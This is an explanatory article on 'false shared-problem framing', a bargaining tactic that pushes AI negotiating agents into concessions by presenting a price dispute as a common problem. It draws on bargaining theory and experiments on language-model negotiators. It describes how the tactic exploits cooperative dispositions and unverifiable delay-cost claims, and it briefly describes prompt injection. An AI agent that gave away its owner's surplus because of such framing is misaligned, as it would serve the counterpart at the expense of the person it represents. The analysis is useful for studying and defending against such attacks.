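# False shared-problem framing as a tactic against AI negotiating agents

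## Dividing a surplus, and the claim that the division is a common problem

False shared-problem framing is a bargaining tactic in which a negotiator presents a contest over who gets how much as a problem both sides share, so that the other side concedes. People can use it on each other or on AI negotiating agents, which are programs that exchange messages and offers on behalf of a person or a firm. These programs are usually built around a language model (a system that produces text). The person or firm is the agent's owner, and the other party, human or AI, is the agent's counterpart.

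For example, a firm wants a refurbished monitor and lets its AI agent pay up to $120. Supplying the monitor costs the seller $80. After a few rounds of offers, the price under discussion is $100. The seller then writes that both of them lose if the talks drag on, so they should solve the problem together by agreeing on $108.

The $120 and the $80 are the two reservation prices. A reservation price is the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal, and it depends on what that party would do if the talks failed. If the firm can get the same monitor from a shop for $120, its agent has no reason to pay this seller more. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) uses the standard name for this fallback, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Neither side usually knows the other's reservation price. If the seller wants $108, the agent cannot tell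 whether the monitor costs that seller $80 or $105.

The gap between the reservation prices is the surplus, in this case $40. A deal at any price from $80 to $120 creates the whole $40, and the price decides who gets it:

| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $92 | $28 | $12 | $40 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| $108 | $12 | $28 | $40 |

Raising the price from $100 to $108 costs the firm $8, which is two-fifths of the gain it would have had at $100, and the seller receives that $8. This is a distributive issue, meaning that one side's gain is the other's equal loss.

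### Why an appeal to common interest is plausible

Price is rarely the only thing to settle. Suppose $10 of the seller's $80 cost pays for a courier to deliver the monitor tomorrow, but the seller's own van will pass the firm's office on Thursday anyway, and the firm has no use for the monitor before Friday. Thursday delivery would lower the seller's cost to $70 and raise the surplus to $50. At a price of $95, each side would then gain $25 instead of $20. The delivery date is an integrative issue, meaning that some agreements on it are better for both sides than others.

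Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues built negotiation games for testing language models in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (2024). They use two people sharing a pizza to show how interests can conflict or coincide. If both are hungry, the number of slices is a distributive issue. If both like cheese, their interests coincide on how much cheese to use. If one is much hungrier and the other loves a thick crust, they can trade slices for crust and both do better. Davidson and colleagues point out that most real-world situations contain such cooperative elements, although most earlier machine-learning research on games concentrated on pure conflict.

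The amounts at stake can be large. Schei and Rognes (2003), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, had 162 business students negotiate in pairs over the delivery date, product range and financing terms for a shipment of television sets. A pair that met halfway on everything earned 4,000 each, or 8,000 together. A pair in which each side gave way on the issue that mattered less to it could earn 10,400 together, 30 percent more.

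So an agent that treated every mention of common interest as a trick would do badly, for example by missing the Thursday delivery. Even when they haggle only over price, both sides would rather agree on some price between $80 and $120 than lose the $40 surplus. Facts like these give the seller's message about $108 its credibility.

The tactic also works better on an agent with a cooperative disposition, which is a built-in or trained tendency to give weight to the other side's interests or to joint benefit. In the monitor example, an agent that values the seller's gain would give less weight to the $8 it loses at a price of $108 than an agent with no such disposition.

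Schei and Rognes tested how a disposition of this kind affects people's results. Students read written instructions as orders from their management. Some were told to maximise their own outcome, and others to maximise both their own outcome and the two companies' total. One member of each pair also learned which orientation to expect from the opponent. When a self-interested negotiator knew that the opponent was cooperative, and the cooperator had no such information, the self-interested side averaged 5,318, almost 60 percent of the total, and the cooperator 3,718. When the cooperator had the information instead, the averages were 5,277 and 4,546, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

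The self-interested side earned about the same whether or not the cooperative side knew its aim. Informed cooperators, however, led their pairs to find more of the joint gain and lost less of it themselves, so the trouble came from holding a cooperative aim without knowing the opponent's. These comparisons rest on small groups (11 and 13 pairs), and Schei and Rognes had first removed pairs in which a member had not adopted the assigned orientation.

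In that experiment, the cooperative aim came from management, so management knew about it. An AI agent may have picked up its cooperative disposition in training, and its owner may not know about it. Ordinary testing can also fail to reveal it. Davidson and colleagues warn that testing a model only in negotiations with copies of itself can overestimate its performance, because other models might exploit its willingness to cooperate.

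### What makes the framing false

The tactic combines a statement of common interest, a distributive demand, and the suggestion that the statement justifies the demand. The statement is often true, since both sides probably do lose if the talks drag on. In the seller's message, the demand is the $108, and only the word "so" suggests that the common interest justifies it.

That suggestion is false. If delay hurts both sides, both have a reason to settle soon, but a deal at $100 or $92 would end the delay just as well as one at $108. The agent could repeat the seller's sentence with $92 in it. Delay can affect the price when it hurts one side more than the other, but the seller has given no information about that.

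The wording does change the question the agent seems to be answering, from how much its owner should pay to whether to help with a joint difficulty. Holding out for $100 then starts to look like obstruction, and nobody is discussing the $8, which is still at stake.

Honest problem-solving can begin with the same words. A seller who writes that both sides lose if this drags on, and then offers Thursday delivery or proposes to close at once at $100, is addressing the problem. A request for $8 more addresses only the seller's income. Some cases are mixed, such as a seller who offers something useful on delivery but asks too much for it. Sincerity is a poor way to tell the two apart, because the owner loses $8 even when a seller half believes the appeal, as some will, or when the seller is an AI, which might use the phrase only because it is common in its training text.

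This tactic differs from lying about facts. If a seller falsely claimed that the monitor cost $105 to supply, an invoice could expose the lie. The message about $108 need not contain any false statements, so an agent could verify every checkable claim in it and still pay too much.

The tactic also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text that a language model will read (for example, an order to ignore the spending limit and accept) so that the model obeys it as if it came from its owner. The seller's message contains no planted instruction, only an ordinary argument from a party whom everybody expects to argue. A filter that searches for planted instructions would therefore miss it, and an agent that never mistook a counterpart's text for its owner's instructions could still find it persuasive.

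### Related tactics among people

Psychologists have studied several related tactics in human negotiators. Their experiments did not isolate the shared-problem claim, so they apply to it only by analogy. But they give an idea of how much a negotiator can gain by misleading someone without lying outright, and how well the other side notices.

The closest related tactic is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In one of the paper's examples, a negotiator knows that their company's sales, which have grown for ten years, will be flat next year. Asked about next year, the negotiator answers that sales have grown consistently over the last ten years. The answer is true, so it is not a lie by commission. Nor is it a lie by omission, which means silently leaving a mistaken belief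 uncorrected, because the negotiator is trying to create one.

Rogers and colleagues measured the effect of the tactic in a face-to-face experiment. Eighty students each played the seller of a plot of land, and people working for the researchers played the buyers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial use. The researchers prompted the sellers to ask which use the buyer planned, and it was always commercial. Sellers who heard the truth were willing to accept $53.6 million on average. The average was $46.5 million among sellers who heard a palter, a true but misleading statement that the buyer had only ever developed residential property. Sellers who heard a flat lie would accept $45.2 million, which was not significantly lower than with the palter. Only 8 percent of the sellers who heard the palter thought the buyer was planning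 commercial use, against 92 percent of those who heard the truth. Before the researchers revealed the facts, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

A second experiment makes the tactic look less profitable. Ninety-eight pairs negotiated over a similar property by online chat, with some buyers instructed to palter and others to answer honestly. The palterers made 16 percent more profit on the deals they closed, but 15 percent of their negotiations ended in deadlock, compared with 2 percent for the honest group. Counting deadlocks as zero profit, the two groups earned practically the same ($10.6 million and $10.5 million). A fifth of the buyers instructed to answer honestly paltered anyway.

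The practice seems to be common. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 percent told Rogers and colleagues that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 percent admitted to lying outright that often. This survey needs more caution than the experiments. Francesca Gino is one of the paper's authors, and the platform Many Co-Authors collects her co-authors' accounts of where the data in their joint articles came from. On the page for this paper, *Living #49*, three of the other four authors report that she was involved in data collection for the executives' survey and for none of the other studies, and the fourth does not know. The platform does not vet these answers.

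The seller's line about both sides losing works much like a palter, because a true sentence leads the listener to a wrong conclusion. But the land sellers came away with a false belief about what the buyer would build, which a direct answer to their question would have corrected. The agent buying the monitor may have every fact right and be wrong only about what follows from them.

False negotiation is less like the tactic itself, but the language used in it is more similar. Glozman and colleagues use the term for talks that one party enters with no intention of reaching an agreement, for instance because it expects better terms later. Such a party has to stall without seeming to, and they predicted that it would hide the stalling behind a show of cooperation. They tested this on 19 pairs of students, who played a high-tech company and a government agency negotiating over a grant and local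 hiring. The pairs held three 20-minute sessions by instant message over a week, and the researchers did not recommend tactics to any of them. In nine pairs, the company's negotiator had private information that the government's negotiator would soon retire and that the successor would be more generous. This company negotiator scored best by avoiding an agreement while keeping the government from walking away.

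Two of those nine negotiations ended in agreement, compared with nine of the ten sincere ones. The false negotiators sent about half as many messages about the terms as the sincere ones (an average of 8.0, compared with 16.6). They also made more than twice as many statements about cooperation and mutual benefit (5.44 per negotiation, compared with 2.20). Glozman and colleagues give as one example, "I believe this solution would be good for both of us."

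The government negotiators did not detect the false negotiators' motive. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how much the other side had wanted no agreement at all, they gave false negotiators an average of 2.22 and sincere ones 2.00, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did find the false negotiators less pleasant to deal with, on all 14 scales that asked about feelings and attitudes.

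The experiment had 19 pairs and used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted difference to count as significant, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The false negotiators also wanted time, whereas the seller of the monitor wants a quick yes. But the seller can talk of mutual benefit just as easily, and in this experiment the people with the least interest in a deal did so most.

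The reverse of false shared-problem framing is to feign a conflict of interest. When both sides want the same thing on an issue and only one has noticed, that negotiator can pretend to want the opposite, "give way", and ask for something in return. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) found this tactic in 28 percent of negotiations in a laboratory simulation. Some participants misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the opponent happened to offer it. People with selfish motives were more likely to use the tactic, and it was rarer when both sides had realised that their interests agreed. It led to favourable outcomes for those who used it.

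*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) illustrates the trick with a man and a woman dividing a basket of three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values apples at $10 each and does not want the oranges. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, which gives each of them $20 in value. If she pretends to like all the fruit equally, three pieces each looks like an even split. She takes the three apples, worth $30 to her, and he takes the three oranges, worth $15 to him, and thinks the deal is fair.

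Gratch and colleagues then tested whether this deception works on people. They showed 75 online participants a scripted dialogue that ended in the same offer for everyone. When the opponent had feigned opposed interests, 88 percent said they would accept, compared with 58 percent when the opponent had been honest, because participants could then see that the other side was keeping most of the gain. The participants were not bargaining for real money and could not make a counteroffer, but the result shows that people judge an offer by how it is presented as well as by what they would receive. The message about $108 relies on the same habit.

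Gratch and colleagues attribute part of the success of feigned opposition to the fixed-pie bias, the common assumption that whatever the other side wants must come at one's own expense. A person with that bias is ready to believe in a conflict that does not exist, but should be rather hard to convince that a real conflict is a common problem. An agent with a cooperative disposition may well start with the opposite assumption. Schei and Rognes cite research in which negotiators who know nothing about an opponent tend to assume that the opponent resembles them, so cooperators expect to meet cooperators. If AI agents do the same, the seller's appeal would only confirm what the agent already believed about the seller. This is a guess from human psychology, and testing it would require experiments on the agents themselves.

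## How a shared cost of delay becomes a concession

The seller's remark about delay is a reason to settle soon, but it fits any price between $80 and $120. Deriving a particular price from it also requires knowing how much each side loses by waiting compared with the other. Bargaining theory has a standard way to calculate when delay justifies a higher price, and similar arithmetic shows why a cooperative agent can end up paying more than the delay justifies.

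### When delay does justify a different price

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, the economist Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The player who receives a proposal can accept it, which ends the game, or refuse it and make a proposal in the next round. There is no last round, but delay leaves both players worse off. In one version of the model, each player has a discount factor, δ (delta), the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it arrives one round later. For a player with a discount factor of 0.9, $20 in the next round is worth $18 now. More patient players have a δ closer to 1.

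The solution depends on what a player could get by refusing. Call the first proposer player 1 and the other player 2. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when player 2 proposes. If player 2 refuses, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y today. Player 1 therefore has to offer δ₂y, has no reason to offer more, and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

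x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

In the monitor example, the surplus is $40, and the price is the seller's $80 cost plus whatever the seller gains. If the seller proposes first, the formula gives these results:

| Seller's δ | Buyer's δ | Seller's share | Seller's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $21.05 | $101.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 55.6% | $22.22 | $102.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71.4% | $28.57 | $108.57 |
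| 0.8 | 0.9 | 35.7% | $14.29 | $94.29 |

Delay hurts both sides in every row, so the seller's remark would always be true, yet the price ranges from $94.29 to $108.57. When the two discount factors are equal, the players divide the surplus almost equally, with the seller getting slightly more because it makes the first offer. If the firm's agent had proposed first, with both factors at 0.9, the price would have been $98.95. Lowering both factors from 0.9 to 0.8 makes delay worse for both sides but changes the price by little more than a dollar.

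The third row is close to the $108 that the seller wants, so the demand would be defensible if each round of waiting reduced the firm's gain by a fifth and the seller's by only a tenth. If the seller openly claimed that delay hurts the firm more, the agent could compare that claim with what the firm knows about its own deadlines, but the seller avoids the comparison by saying that delay hurts "both" sides.

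Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum, and there the comparison between the players' costs matters even more. A first proposer with the lower cost takes the entire surplus, while one with the higher cost keeps only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round. If each round costs the seller $1 and the firm $2, the seller, proposing first, would get all $40. With the costs swapped, it would get $1. This version fails to determine a price only when both sides bear the same cost of delay. The seller's condition and the firm's condition then become the same equation, and with costs of $1 each, any gain for the seller from $1 to $40 satisfies it.

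These results are so sharp because the model assumes that both players know each other's costs and reason perfectly. They agree in the first round, so the delay never happens and matters only as a threat. People don't bargain this precisely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave its players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. To fit the data, the model had to allow for a bias towards refusing inequitable offers.

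The direction of the effect seems to hold in a real market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2020 study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which buyers and sellers also take turns making offers. In that study, more patient buyers got lower prices.

### What a cooperative disposition adds

In Rubinstein's model, admitting that delay hurts is unwise. If the seller's discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.9, with the buyer's still at 0.9, the price would fall from $101.05 to $94.29. A self-interested buyer who hears "we both lose if this drags on" should hold firm, because the seller has just admitted a weakness. A cooperative buyer may concede, because it also wants to prevent the seller's loss.

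A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. The agent's other-regarding weight, λ, is how much it values a dollar to the counterpart relative to a dollar to its owner. At λ = 0 the agent values only its owner's dollars, and at λ = 1 it values both sides' dollars equally.

Suppose the agent sees two options. It can concede x dollars now and close the deal. Or it can refuse, and then n more rounds follow before the deal closes at the price already under discussion. Each of those rounds costs the owner c and the counterpart c′. Compared with refusing, conceding costs the owner x but saves nc. The counterpart gains x and also saves nc′. The agent multiplies the counterpart's gain by λ, adds it to the owner's, and concedes if the total is not negative:

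−x + nc + λ(x + nc′) ≥ 0

Solving for x gives the most that the agent will concede:

x ≤ n(c + λc′) / (1 − λ)

Suppose the price under discussion for the monitor is $100, three rounds remain (n = 3), and each round costs each side $1 (c = c′ = 1). The seller is asking for $8 more.

| λ | Value to the agent of ending the delay | Cost to the agent of each dollar conceded | Most it will concede | Answer to the $8 demand |
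|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $3 | refuses |
| 0.25 | $3.75 | $0.75 | $5 | refuses |
| 0.5 | $4.50 | $0.50 | $9 | accepts |
| 0.8 | $5.40 | $0.20 | $27 | accepts |
| 0.9 | $5.70 | $0.10 | $57 | accepts |

The agent switches from refusing to accepting at a λ of about 0.45. With λ = 0.5, accepting $108 costs the firm $8 and saves it $3 of delay, so the firm ends up $5 worse off than if the agent had refused. The seller ends up $11 better off. The agent counts half of that gain, $5.50, which outweighs the firm's $5 loss, so it accepts. By its own standard it has not made a mistake, but the seller has charged the firm $8 to avoid a delay that would have cost the two sides only $6 in total.

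A cooperative disposition raises the limit in two ways. The agent counts the counterpart's saved costs as well as its owner's, which can at most double the value of ending the delay in this example, from $3 to $6. It also treats a conceded dollar as less than a full loss, because it values the counterpart's gains. As λ nears 1, the loss from each conceded dollar shrinks towards zero while the benefit of closing stays near $6, so the limit grows without bound. It is $597 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, the agent will accept any price that ends the talks sooner, because moving a dollar from one side to the other changes nothing it cares about.

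An instruction to maximise the joint gain would give an agent λ = 1. The cooperative students in Schei and Rognes's experiment had a milder instruction, to maximise both their own outcome and the total. If the two aims have equal weight, λ is 0.5, because the student's own dollars count twice and the opponent's once.

The firm's reservation price would stop the concession at $20, provided that the agent respects it, but that is the firm's entire gain from a deal at $100. When λ is above about 0.74, the agent's own weighing of costs and benefits would let it concede all of that gain. λ = 0 is still not the right setting for everyone, since a firm that buys from the same supplier every month may want its agent to give that supplier's costs some weight. The owner loses when the agent's λ is higher than the owner would have chosen, or when the other numbers in the formula are wrong.

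### When the cost of delay is only a claim

The firm can estimate c for itself. For c′, and often for n, the agent has only the counterpart's word.

An agent with λ = 0 ignores c′, so the seller's claimed losses don't affect its limit, but a cooperative agent is more exposed to such claims. At λ = 0.25, the true figures in the example give a limit of $5, so the agent rejects the $8 demand. If the seller claims to lose $4 a round instead of $1, and the agent believes it, the limit rises to exactly $8. Each extra dollar of claimed cost per round adds $3 to the limit at λ = 0.5 and $12 at λ = 0.8.

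Exaggerating n works on every agent, including a selfish one. With λ = 0, the agent would pay $1 for each round it expects to avoid, so a seller who convinces it that eight more rounds are coming can get $8. At λ = 0.5, each claimed round adds $3 to the limit. The seller can also make the claim true by stalling. The delay is then a threat, although the message presents it as a problem both sides face.

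The seller partly invented the choice between conceding now and arguing for three more rounds. Under the model's assumptions, refusing eventually leads back to $100. If the agent expected further bargaining to bring the price down to $97, its limit would be $3 lower, and with λ = 0.5 it would turn down the $8. The seller could also end the delay immediately by accepting $100. This would be in its own interest, since three more rounds would cost it $3, and it should prefer even $98 today to $100 three rounds from now.

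### How language-model agents respond to time pressure

The arithmetic assumes that the agent weighs the cost of delay in an orderly way. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how language models respond to time in negotiations. They did not test the claim of a shared problem, so they are only indirect evidence about the tactic.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the wording of the seller's message. Two copies of the same large language model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on seven issues, such as salary, vacation and starting date. Each had a private table of points. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds but no clock, and the software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, the speed of human speech.

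Most of the tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, an OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT at the time. When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, they closed 12 of 300 deals, or 4 percent. When each incoming message stated how many seconds were left, they closed 97 of 300, or 32 percent. The same model closed 98 to 100 percent of deals when the limit was a number of turns, so a lack of bargaining skill does not explain the failures.

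Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a fixed line telling the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. The line did not state how much time was left, and it appeared above every message an agent received, including the first, when most of the time remained. Even so, closure was higher than with the countdown, both at the 360-second limit and across all limits combined. Mentioning time was not enough to produce this effect. In a later batch, a reminder of the original time budget at every turn raised closure only from 2.3 to 6.7 percent, compared with 23 percent for the countdown.

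So a vague phrase about urgency affected this model more than an exact number did. That should worry an owner whose agent receives similarly vague messages, like the seller's. But the researchers' software supplied the urgency line and showed it to both agents, whereas in the tactic one party supplies it and attaches a price.

The study measured whether deals closed, not who gave way. The countdown condition offers one hint about concessions. Under the same time limit, the odds that an agent would accept an offer of a given value to it were more than six times higher with the countdown than without it. The agents were accepting terms they would otherwise have turned down. Since both sides had the countdown, this need not have favoured either, and the combined value of the final proposals was almost the same (19,454 points with the countdown and 19,476 without). For the urgency line, Sehgal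 and colleagues report only whether deals closed.

Closing was also usually the right choice, and the time limit was a real shared problem. If time ran out, each side got only its fallback of 4,500 points, far less than half the value of those final proposals.

The results varied considerably between models. With the countdown, the deal closure rate rose from 44.7 to 72.0 percent for the older GPT-4.1, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed hardly any deals with or without it. Only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant.

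An agent can make a concession without lowering its closure rate. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 language-model agents bargained over a single price with a simulated counterpart that followed fixed rules. The most advanced models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they kept. The agents had to infer the counterpart's hidden urgency from its prices and messages, much as the firm's agent has to judge what delay really costs the seller.

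### Patience in the prompt and the owner's real cost of waiting

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to putting Rubinstein's discount factors into practice. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on how many units of a product to supply and for what total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents' prompts stated both sides' discount factors and explained how each round of delay would reduce their profits. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of itself.

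The less patient side did get less, but the effect was much weaker than theory predicts:

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% |

The theoretical shares come from a version of the model that allows for the buyer's private information. Rubinstein's simpler formula, averaged over who proposes first, gives similar figures of 11 and 89 percent.

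These results fit parts of both accounts of delay. Buyers took a larger share when the seller was the impatient one, so on balance the agents treated a counterpart's cost of delay as an advantage rather than a reason for generosity. But they pressed that advantage much less than they could have. They may have given some weight to the other side's interests, had a habit of splitting things roughly in half, or been unable to work out the equilibrium. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

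In Liang and Xu's study, four factors (patience, the model's capability tier, who proposes first and the level of demand) together explain only about 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. The 90 percent they report for patience is a share of that explained variation, not of the total. An owner who knew both sides' discount factors would still be unable to predict the split in any one negotiation.

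Another experiment found no orderly response to pressure. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over a house that the seller would sell for at least $225,000 and the buyer would buy for at most $235,000. Six versions of the instructions gave one or both sides either a strong position (a good fallback and little time pressure) or a weak one (a poor fallback and a lot of time pressure). With details of the house included, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six. With o4-mini, the seller got a higher median price when weak ($235,000) than when strong ($226,300).

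Shah and colleagues tested four small OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed, and they varied time pressure together with the fallback, so their results don't separate the two effects. The results still give reason to doubt that a model told about time pressure will weigh it sensibly. The agents in Liang and Xu's study may have done better partly because they had an explicit formula for what delay cost them. The seller's message about $108 gives the firm's agent no such formula.

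For an owner, the most important part of Liang and Xu's work is its distinction between two kinds of patience. In the classical theory, a player's discount factor reflects how much waiting costs that player. An owner who delegates to a language model has two discount factors. *Economic patience* reflects the owner's real cost of waiting. *Strategic patience* is the discount factor the owner writes into the prompt, which can be any value the owner chooses.

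To see whether the choice matters, they kept the counterpart's factor at 0.9 and set the tested agent's at 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They then worked out what the owner would have earned given its real cost of waiting. The number in the prompt changed the owner's payoff, but the best number depended on the role and the model:

- When the owner's real factor was 0.9, stating it truthfully was best on average for all nine models as sellers. Five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt made them *less* patient than their owner.
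- When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers if the prompt overstated their patience at 0.9. Among buyers, the truthful number was best for four models, a higher one for three and a lower one for two.

So there is no general rule that an agent should act as patient as possible. Liang and Xu also picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gains from adjusting the number. There is firmer evidence that text about patience changes what an agent settles for even when the owner's real cost of waiting stays the same. The text in this study came from the owner, but the tactic depends on whether a counterpart's message could shift an agent's behaviour in the same way, which is a separate question.

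The distinction also affects how much weight an owner should give the cost of delay. Liang and Xu point out that a round of messages between two agents takes seconds, and that the real waiting time in a business comes from steps such as human review and approval. If no person has to read the messages, three more rounds might cost the firm a few cents. If each round costs each side one cent, an agent in the illustrative model concedes at most 3 cents at λ = 0 and 9 cents at λ = 0.5. Conceding the $8 would require a λ above 0.99.

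If the seller says that every round costs it $3, and an agent with λ = 0.5 believes this, the limit rises from 9 cents to $9.06 and the $8 demand succeeds. The agents in Liang and Xu's experiments never had to judge such a claim, because their prompts disclosed both sides' patience from the start. Liang and Xu describe undisclosed patience or urgency as common in real negotiations and leave it to future work.

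## How cooperative wording and agreeable training change what AI agents concede

The evidence in this section is indirect, because none of the experiments tested a false shared-problem claim on an AI negotiator. Some changed how a situation was described without changing the payoffs, as the seller's message about $108 does. Others measured what agents with a cooperative disposition concede.

### The same payoffs in different words

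Researchers often use the Prisoner's Dilemma to study cooperation between two players, who separately choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

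In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) found that people cooperated far more when told they were playing the Community Game than when told they were playing the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were the same. Lorè and Heydari ran an early test on language models in 2023, placing similar games in different social settings, but newer models have long since replaced the ones they used.

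Cooperating in these games differs from conceding on price because cooperation creates value. If the other player cooperates, a player who also cooperates gives up 2 points and the other gains 3. If the other player defects, the cooperating player gives up 1 point and the other gains 4. An agent with an other-regarding weight (λ) above two-thirds would always cooperate. Paying $8 more for the monitor creates no value, apart from any saving on delay, so without such a saving no agent with λ below 1 would agree to it. The games can show whether wording makes an agent more cooperative, but not how many dollars it would then concede.

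*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) directly compared friendly and competitive wording and found very little difference. Language models played a public goods game in which four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributed one lost 0.6 tokens, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. One set of instructions called the players "teammates working together", another said they were competing and that tokens in the pot would also go to their "rivals", and a third was neutral.

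Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Varying the model size, the technical settings and the three wordings gave 360 versions of the experiment. On average, neither the teammate wording nor the rival wording significantly changed players' first-round contributions. However, the rival wording led small models to contribute more and large models to contribute less. Teo's explanation is that a model has to be large enough to understand the wording before it can react sensibly to it. The teammate wording, which is closer to the seller's appeal, showed no such difference between small and large models.

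The study is a working draft by a single author and covers one old family of models. The rival instructions also told players to maximise their own earnings, so they changed the goal as well as the label. The new goal alone could explain why the larger models contributed less.

In some games, players could pay to take tokens away from each other. Teo also varied what the instructions called this, using "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or an assignment of "points", while keeping the cost and effect the same. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the average contribution in the last round was 5.9 tokens out of 20 when the word was "points" and 10.7 when it was "punishment". With the 7-billion-parameter model, "fee" produced the highest contributions and "punishment" the lowest, so harsher words did not consistently go with higher contributions.

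### Leaving out the numbers, or adding a moral

The seller doesn't say who would receive the $8. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a related difference in *GT-HARMBENCH* by describing the same conflicts with and without numerical payoffs. They wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each with the structure of a classic game. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The basic version describes the consequences only in words.

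The comparison covered 14 models and two of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. Adding numbers to the stories reduced the share of choices that were best for the two sides together by 10.6 percentage points, and raised the share that matched what game theory predicts for self-interested players by 7.7 points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 percent of the time.

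The models in this average differed widely. The share of choices that were best for both sides fell by 15 to 30 percentage points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative.

For some models, then, describing the scenario only in words makes cooperation more likely. This fits the concern about the seller's message, but numbers may affect the result in two ways. They may make the conflict of interest easier to see, and may also make the scenario look like a textbook exercise, where the standard answer is to defect. A price negotiation already contains numbers and doesn't look like a textbook exercise, so the effect there could be smaller.

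Cooperative messages can also have the opposite effect. Cobben and colleagues tested six models in a set of games, adding either non-binding messages between the players or binding agreements. These additions improved joint outcomes on average across all the games, but in Chicken, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and to 38 percent with agreements. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. They treated a promise to give way as an opportunity, as a self-interested buyer should treat a seller's admission that delay hurts.

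Moral language had a more consistent effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Their main model was GPT-5.2. One version renamed the two options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" but kept the payoffs unchanged. Agents cooperated more in this version than with the usual names or with a version that described the options in terms of risk.

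The renaming resembles the seller's message, which makes holding out for $100 look like obstruction. In the games between two agents, average payoffs also rose, because both agents had read the same moral wording and cooperated more. If only one agent had read it, that agent would have had no assurance that its partner would cooperate more too. Against a partner that defects, every extra cooperative move lowers the cooperator's score and raises the partner's.

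### Being told that the other side is similar

A counterpart can also claim common ground by saying that the two sides are alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to this kind of information in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave a similarity score for the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and they sampled each decision ten times.

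When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected practically every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent:

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moved gradually from defecting to cooperating |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating |
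| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moved from defecting to cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80 percent similarity (70 percent of the time), then stopped |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning these models wrote before choosing. Maximising their own payoff was an important consideration for all the models, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. They typically argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to mutual cooperation and defecting to mutual defection. The λ model does not cover this reasoning, which even an agent with λ = 0 can use. A false claim of similarity could then mislead such an agent about its own interest.

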